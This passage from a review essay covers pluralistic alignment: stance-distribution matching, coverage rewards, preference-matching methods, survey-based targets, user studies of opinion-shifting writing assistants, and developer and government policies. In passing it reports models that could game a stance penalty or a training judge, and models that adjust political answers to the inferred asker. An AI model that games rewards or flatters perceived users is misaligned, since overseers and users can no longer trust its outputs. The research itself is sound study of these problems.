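The theorems assume that the developer knows how often the policy expresses each view on each prompt. Measuring these frequencies would take many samples per prompt, so the practical method, stance-distribution matching (SDM), makes several approximations.

The developer picks a dimension of disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism, and sets target shares for a seven-point scale between its two ends. One language model judge decides which training questions engage that dimension. At each update, the policy writes eight answers to each of eight questions, and a second judge places each answer to a relevant question on the scale. A running histogram of roughly the last 256 usable answers serves as the estimate p̂ of the policy's current shares. Each usable answer with stance s then receives its ordinary reward plus

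$$\kappa\,\big[\log q(s) - \log \hat p(s)\big].$$

For a 95/5 policy with a 60/40 target and κ = 1, an opposing answer gains 2.08 and a supporting one loses 0.46. Both amounts shrink to zero as the histogram approaches the target. Answers that the judge flags as malformed, such as refusals or answers that never address the question, get a fixed score below that of any usable answer so that the policy can't avoid the stance penalty by writing nonsense.

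The histogram pools answers to all the relevant questions. A policy could therefore support the phone ban in every answer and oppose school uniforms in every answer, and still meet a 50/50 target across the two questions. Dierking and colleagues say a pooled target is arguably more natural, since what matters in deployment is the proportion of views across the prompts people send. With such a policy, though, a person who asks only about phones would hear one side every time. The pooled version gives up the distributional pluralism on individual questions that the theorems would guarantee.

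The theorems don't cover this version. It also applies the penalty toward the reference model through the K₃ estimator in the loss, which doesn't produce the reverse KL gradient that the theory assumes.

Dierking and colleagues ran SDM twice on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using open-ended versions of the CDEval dilemmas. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target for another dimension.

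| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded side | Achievement | Indulgence |
| Default answers on the rewarded side, first checkpoint to last | 43% to 97% | 82% to 91% |
| Dimension with a target | Acceptance of hierarchy | Individualism |
| Divergence from the target, before and after | 0.58 to 0.24 | 1.12 to 0.67 |

The reward took full effect on the dimension without a target, while the other dimension moved toward its target. In the first run, the answers started mostly on the side of equality and ended up clustered at both ends of the scale, as the developers had asked.

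The second result is weaker than the fall from 1.12 to 0.67 implies. Both targets gave the neutral midpoint a share of zero, and reverse KL heavily penalizes any neutral answer under such a target, even after the slight smoothing that keeps the divergence finite. Neutral answers fell from 24% to 14% in this run. On the rounded figures, the split between neutral and one-sided answers accounts for about 1.11 of the initial divergence and 0.56 of the final one, so the balance among one-sided answers must have been close to the target before training and slightly further from it afterward. Dierking and colleagues note that many questions about individualism also involve indulgence, so the reward was affecting the same answers.

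The judge's midpoint includes answers that give real weight to both sides. Setting the midpoint's target to zero trains the model not to write these balanced answers, so in these runs training for distributional pluralism reduced Overton pluralism. A developer could avoid this by giving the midpoint a nonzero target.

The evidence has two other limits. The same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, so the policy may have learned to produce what that particular judge scores highly. The evaluation also compares the trained policy with the starting model, not with a policy trained on the same questions using the reward alone. Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and leave open whether SDM preserves steerability.

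### Rewarding breadth without setting shares

Some methods encourage a wider range of views without specifying how common each should be. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewards a single response for covering many perspectives. Its training data come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with perspectives that a model wrote and people reviewed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and added perspectives where needed so that each situation had at least five.

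The policy writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and the reward has three parts. Coverage is the fraction of the reference perspectives that the list matches, according to a sentence-similarity model. If the data contain five perspectives on the phone ban and the response matches four, coverage is 0.8. The matching is one-to-one, so one vague sentence can't count for several perspectives. Uniqueness is the fraction of listed perspectives that differ from one another. The third part is a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers optimized this reward using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the reference model.

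The coverage scores are based on natural language inference, which checks whether one text implies another. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.6 with a prompt that didn't ask for several perspectives and 27.2 with one that did. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked for several perspectives. The trained model scored higher on situations with five reference perspectives (54.6) than on those with ten (42.3).

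Coverage does not depend on how many people hold a view, so a view held by 1% of the public counts as much as one held by 80%. The policy can get the maximum reward by giving the same broad answer every time. In this case, concentration under a reverse KL penalty does little harm, because that one answer contains all the views. The reference list of views matters much more, since expressing a view that is missing from it adds nothing to the reward.

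*Diverse Preference Optimization* changes the pairs used in DPO training. It samples a pool of responses to each prompt, scores their quality, and pairs a rare, high-quality response, as the preferred one, with a common, low-quality response. If the model opposes the phone ban 5% of the time, a pool of 16 responses has a 56% chance of including at least one opposing answer, which training can then favor. But the rule doesn't stop at 40% or any other chosen share. As long as opposition is the rarer good answer, new pairs will keep favoring it, which would tend to push the model toward an even split. And if the quality score comes from pooled ratings, it may rank opposing answers too low to be used as preferred responses.

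Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* that matching a preference distribution neglects how useful people find the responses. Their reward adds an entropy bonus to human votes on logged responses. As in preference matching, a response's ideal probability is then proportional to e raised to its reward from votes, so a response with four votes would be about 20 times as likely as one with a single vote. The resulting mix of views depends on how the developer scales the votes.

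### Where the target comes from

All of the methods with explicit shares reproduce the target they are given, so the target determines the range of views, as the reference model and β do in standard training. Yao and colleagues allow the target to come from counts in the data or from people who set it in advance for reasons of fairness. With SDM, the developer chooses the target. Its experiments used two symmetric distributions that were chosen for the test rather than taken from a population.

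Survey targets have a firmer basis, but Wu and Bodhwani stress that they are estimates, which get less accurate as groups get smaller. SubPOP reports that resampling the white respondents to OpinionQA's surveys moves their answers by an average distance of 0.012, while resampling the Muslim respondents, who made up 0.7% of one typical survey, moves theirs by 0.089. A model that matched the recorded Muslim answers exactly would therefore be matching a good deal of sampling noise. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B was also further from the Muslim respondents (0.159) than from the white respondents (0.097).

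Researchers have mostly used countries' distributions of views as the target. In Wu and Bodhwani's review of work available by October 2026, 10 of the 18 entries on distributional pluralism concerned countries or regions, 5 concerned subgroups and 3 concerned a population as a whole. A national target is convenient because international surveys report one, but it gives the model no information about which people within the country disagree.

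Most questions that people ask a chatbot have never appeared in a survey. One option is to have a model like SubPOP's predict the missing distribution and use the prediction as the target. Its average error on unseen questions is about 0.1, which would turn an 80/20 split into something like 70/30 or 90/10. More data would reduce this error slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that lowering it to 0.07 with Mistral-7B would take 25 times as many training examples. They also list tracking changes in opinion as an open problem.

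SDM handles new questions by applying one target to every prompt that its judge classifies as relevant. The developer doesn't need to survey people on each question, but the public doesn't divide the same way on every question that involves individual freedom, for example. A 60/40 target for the whole dimension would make the model dispute points that nearly everyone accepts, unless the developer also decides which questions are contested. Go and colleagues' f-DPG could in principle accept a separate target for each prompt. Dierking and colleagues point out that this would require a set of constraints for every prompt, whereas earlier prompt-level experiments imposed only one constraint on each.

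### From answer letters to free text

Little work has tested whether a distribution learned on multiple-choice questions would carry over to free text. Suh and colleagues measured only the probabilities of answer letters. Yao and colleagues measured text, but they reported the shares of the belief tokens, and the text often did not match those tokens.

There is better evidence that a one-sided position carries over from one answer format to another. In Dierking and colleagues' supervised runs, which used only multiple-choice questions, almost three-quarters of the shift in Llama's free-text answers came within the first 48 updates. Transfer also happened in the other direction, since the SDM runs trained only on free text and the rise from 43% to 97% on the rewarded side was measured on a test with answer letters.

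A 60/40 split between two views is harder to transfer across answer formats than a preference for one view. A model that has learned to favor one side can do so in any format, but to reproduce a split it needs the right probabilities at the point where its answer commits to a side. When the model answers with a letter, it commits at the first token. In an essay, it may commit only after several sentences, or never if it tends to describe both positions. A model tuned on survey answers could therefore put 40% probability on the letter for "oppose" and still write a balanced paragraph every time.

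A researcher could test this fairly easily by removing the answer options from SubPOP's held-out questions, sampling 100 written answers to each, and having people label the stances. For a view with a true share of 20%, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points per question, which is small enough to detect when a view still appears in the model's multiple-choice answers but has disappeared from its written ones.

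## Effects on users and the dispute over how wide the range should be

The range of views a model expresses matters more if what it writes influences people. Researchers have tested for this influence by having people write with AI suggestions, talk to chatbots and read AI summaries. Most of these experiments are about AI use in general, because they used only finished commercial models or told the model to take a side. Only one compared a base model with a model trained on human feedback.

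### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced freelance writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, the RLHF model from the OpinionQA study). When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. GPT-3.5 then summarized each essay as a list of key points, and the researchers measured how much these points overlapped in wording.

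| | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than unaided ones, but essays written with the base model, GPT-3, were not. Writers relied on the two models about equally, accepting about 70% of suggestions from either one and getting roughly a third of their text from it. The points writers contributed themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3, so the narrowing came from the text InstructGPT supplied.

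This is the best evidence that training on human feedback can narrow what people write, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization. InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage that removed most of the diversity in Olmo 3, and the experiment didn't vary the divergence. The effect was modest, an 8% rise in similarity over unaided writing, and the tests probably overstate its significance somewhat because each writer contributed several essays. The results also measure overlap in wording, which is a poor indicator of similarity in opinion.

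### Western suggestions for Indian writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 60 Indian and 58 American participants four short writing tasks in English. Participants described a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

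Suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average embedding similarity from 0.48 to 0.54. They also reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying a writer's country from 90.6% to 83.5% across all tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% on the email task, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55%. The suggestions shifted writing more toward American style than toward Indian style, though both effects were small.

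The suggestions had less effect on the choice of topic. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet Indians wrote about Christmas at about the same rate with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24). The change was easier to see in the descriptions. In the researchers' example, an unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while a writer with suggestions described lights, sweets and family gatherings.

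In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so the model could produce them but didn't by default. Agarwal and colleagues didn't include a base model, so the Western default may come from the pretraining text as much as from anything developers did afterwards.

### More extreme or more neutral

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their opinion on political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the participant could edit. More than 10,000 readers rated the human and AI-assisted paragraphs without knowing which was which.

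AI assistance made writers seem about 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. It also made them seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities readers rated. Writers said they didn't want to appear more extreme, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

The study had no base-model comparison, but a follow-up experiment is relevant to preference training. The researchers trained reward models to predict how readers would perceive a writer's position, had the AI generate several candidate paragraphs, and picked the one that best preserved that position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Training on such preferences would therefore reward some of the distortion, and changing the penalty divergence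 wouldn't remove that incentive.

A smaller experiment found a shift toward neutrality instead. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of their text than among people without access. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

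Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Three models revised the first drafts using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. In one example, a model asked only to fix grammar changed a conclusion from "not ready" for self-driving cars to not ready until the country can introduce them efficiently.

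The two sets of results may be compatible. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues told the model their position, and it wrote a more forceful version of it. Participants in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues could ask for an essay without stating a position, which leaves the model to write from its default position. In both studies, the assisted texts became more alike.

### From writing to belief

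People who write something they didn't originally believe may come to believe it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) by having 1,506 Americans write a post about whether social media is good for society. A hidden prompt made GPT-3 argue one side in its suggestions. Participants who saw these suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side in a given sentence. In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the model that favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Even among people who disagreed with the model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

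Later experiments by some of the same researchers produced a similar result on subjects such as the death penalty and voting by felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part, and that those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer did little to reduce the shift. Based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat (2026) suggests in *Reactive Writers* that this happens because reading and judging suggestions becomes the main activity, which leaves writers less room to develop their own ideas, though they still feel in control.

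The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so the results don't show how one-sided ordinary training makes a model. But they do suggest how a model could affect users if its default output collapsed to one view. An assistant that supports the phone ban in 99% of its suggestions would resemble the ones in these experiments, whether a prompt, the raters or a weak penalty made it one-sided.

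Models not prompted to take a side seem to have smaller effects. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and the student protests of 1968. Average opinions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's. They were 3.67 after deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 after deliberately conservative ones. The default effect is small, was measured for only two events and was not significant within any single ideological group. It also concerns which way a model leans rather than how many views it expresses.

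The most direct evidence on the spread of beliefs gives little sign of narrowing. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. They compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it in small groups. Opinions moved in broadly similar directions in both settings, but their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale after the AI conversations and fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the safest reading is that the conversations neither narrowed nor clearly widened the range. The six models had very similar effects, so a shared slant could still shift the average opinion without reducing the spread.

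These conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the effects of years of use could differ. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials in which a biased AI disagreed with them, and repeated interaction made their own judgments more biased. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange messages through a biased AI system, and finds that the bias grows as the messages circulate. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an assistant instructed to be neutral pulled groups from extreme views toward the middle. Language models played the people, so the result is a hypothesis about human groups.

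### The case for matching the population

If people do absorb a model's views, there is a good argument for distributional pluralism. Suppose the public splits 80/20 on the phone ban, and a third of writers adopt whatever position the model suggests, regardless of their own. The essays they produce would then divide as follows:

| Model's behavior | Essays supporting the ban | Essays opposing it | Essays taking no side |
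| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always supports the ban | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Supports it 80% of the time, opposes it 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Always presents both sides | 53% | 13% | 33% |

Only the proportional model leaves the public's mix of views unchanged. This matters even more if developers train later models on the resulting text. With a model that always supports the ban, opposition would shrink by a third each round, from 20% to under 3% after five rounds. With a proportional model, the developer also doesn't have to decide which side of a dispute deserves more attention.

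Critics reply that a person who asks once gets one opinion, chosen at random. In the example, the proportional model would lead about 11% of writers to argue for a side they didn't hold, compared with 7% for the model that always supports the ban. The proportional model still preserves the overall split of views, because it moves equal numbers of people in each direction. Real writers are less passive than the example assumes, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the model. But the example shows that protecting the public's range of views and protecting each person's own view are different goals.

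A second objection is that surveys record errors and prejudice along with considered opinions. If 15% of a population holds a minority group in contempt, a model that matched the population would express that contempt in 15% of its answers. A defender of proportionality can exclude such views and rescale the rest, or match the opinions people hold after deliberation. Both remedies weaken much of proportionality's appeal, because someone has to decide which opinions to exclude or what counts as good deliberation.

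Majorities also differ by country. If 80% of people in one country support a policy and 30% in another do, a model that serves equal numbers of both and matches their combined opinion will express support for it 55% of the time, which matches neither country. Setting a separate target for each country avoids this, but the same problem remains among groups within each country. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a developer who gives every perspective equal weight can double a view's influence by listing it as two perspectives.

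A model's answers can closely match the distribution of views in a group and still leave out a minority. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70/20/10 over three answers and the model's answers split 70/30/0. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. A developer who wants proportionality to protect small minorities therefore needs a separate check for missing answers.

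### Balanced answers and steerable defaults

A response that presents every reasonable view doesn't leave what a user learns to chance. Everyone who asks about the phone ban learns, without having to ask again, that phones distract students and that parents want to reach their children in an emergency. People with unpopular opinions also see their views explained to every user instead of one in five.

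People often want something other than a balanced survey of the debate. A person writing a letter to a school board needs help with one position, and an autocomplete suggestion is too short to present two. Balanced answers can also become evasive. And if people adopt the model's neutrality as they adopt its other positions, fewer of them will take a side, as in the last row of the table. Supporters of balance can answer that an undecided reader who knows both arguments is better off than one who has absorbed only one.

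Listing more views doesn't always improve an answer either. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring validity alongside coverage, where validity is the share of a response's views that people support. If a response lists eight views on the phone ban and people hold only four of them, its validity is 50%, regardless of its coverage. Rewarding coverage alone would encourage models to list views that nobody holds.

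Others would keep one stable default and let users change it. Their best argument is that people know what to expect. A school can check the default before adopting the model, journalists can test it, and a user who wants the opposing case can ask for it. Developers don't have to guess which population a user belongs to. The default could be a balanced answer, so the two positions are often compatible.

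This approach depends on users noticing the default and being able to change it. Autocomplete tools usually don't let them change it, and most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants didn't notice the slant. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the warning didn't reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Post-training can also make models harder to steer, and users who always steer toward their own side may never encounter opposing views.

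A model can also respond to steering without accurately representing the group it is asked to speak for. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model's distance from a group's real answers before and after the instruction. If 40% of a group opposes the ban, and a model asked to answer as a member of that group moves from 5% opposition to 90%, it has responded to the instruction, but its error has grown from 35 percentage points to 50.

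### Facts, opinions and the people who separate them

Nobody in this dispute wants variety in answers to settled factual questions, where training should concentrate the model's answers on the correct one. A model that matched public opinion would repeat common misconceptions, and a balanced answer would treat them as more credible than they are.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Researchers can study how school phone bans affect grades and bullying, but whether schools should ban phones also depends on how much freedom students should have, which research can't settle. A good answer could state the evidence with the same confidence every time and present several views on the values. To achieve this, developers must treat parts of one response differently, but the divergences used in preference optimization apply to the whole response.

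The boundary is hard to draw because public disagreement doesn't show whether a question is open. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is inconclusive or if many people agree with it, and these two tests conflict when many people reject a well-supported finding. Relying on agreement can also exclude minority accounts, which may be fringe errors but may also be versions that the majority left out. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that because majority accounts of history and science appear more often in text, models will spread them far more often than minority ones. It adds that safety restrictions can keep models from discussing violence against marginalized groups.

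Accurate statements can also convey an opinion. Shu and colleagues' liberal and conservative summaries were both factually accurate, but they shifted readers' opinions in different directions because they emphasized different points. A model could therefore pass every fact check and still express only one view of an event.

In practice, several groups decide which questions are contested without consulting one another. Developers write instructions that list contested topics. Raters treat a question as settled whenever they prefer a firm answer to a hedged one. Stance-distribution matching uses a language model judge to determine which questions have a target distribution. Governments influence the decision as customers and regulators.

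People are also less persuaded by factual corrections from a model they see as partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model tried to correct misconceptions. A strong warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A reputation for fairness on contested questions may therefore help a model convey facts, but it would also make a hidden slant more persuasive.

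### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly, especially those with reliable evidence behind them, and present perspectives from anywhere on the opinion spectrum when a user asks. It should not stay neutral about clear moral wrongs such as slavery and genocide. The default is close to Overton pluralism, and the rule about requests is steerable pluralism. The first draft, from May 2024, came somewhat closer to proportionality because it included a rule that each perspective should get space according to its level of support. But the rule applied to space within one response, so a model could follow it and still give every user the same answer.

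Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognize. This reticence applies only to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults.

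By default, Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer an opinion on the phone ban. A proportional model would break this rule by generating arguments for the ban in four conversations out of five and against it in the fifth.

Anthropic's main published test, from November 2025, measures something narrower than the standard in the constitution. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair requests the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A grader model checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs but acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46% of responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 94% and 28%. Both models have since been superseded, but the results show that a model can help both sides equally well without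 giving balanced answers.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and varied how slanted the questions were. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models also adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. When asked which answer the person behind a bare survey question would prefer, the models picked one associated with Democrats 75% of the time. Introducing the person as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers away from Democrats' views by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This sensitivity to the user complicates any test of a model's default opinions, since its answers can partly reflect a guess about who is asking.

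President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies. The rules apply only to federal purchases.

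The first principle calls for a narrow range of answers to factual questions. The exception for judgments that users prompt allows steerable pluralism. Neutrality is harder to classify, because a model could be neutral by explaining every side or by declining to discuss the subject, and only the first is Overton pluralism. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and critics can fairly object that this choice is itself a political judgment about which views count as neutral.

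None of these documents sets a goal for a model to present views in proportion to how common they are, although much of the research does. In Wu and Bodhwani's review, 18 of 38 entries concern distributional pluralism and 16 concern steerable pluralism. Only 4 concern Overton pluralism, the closest match to the default behavior that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. None of those 4 examines whether the range of reasonable views should differ between countries or groups.
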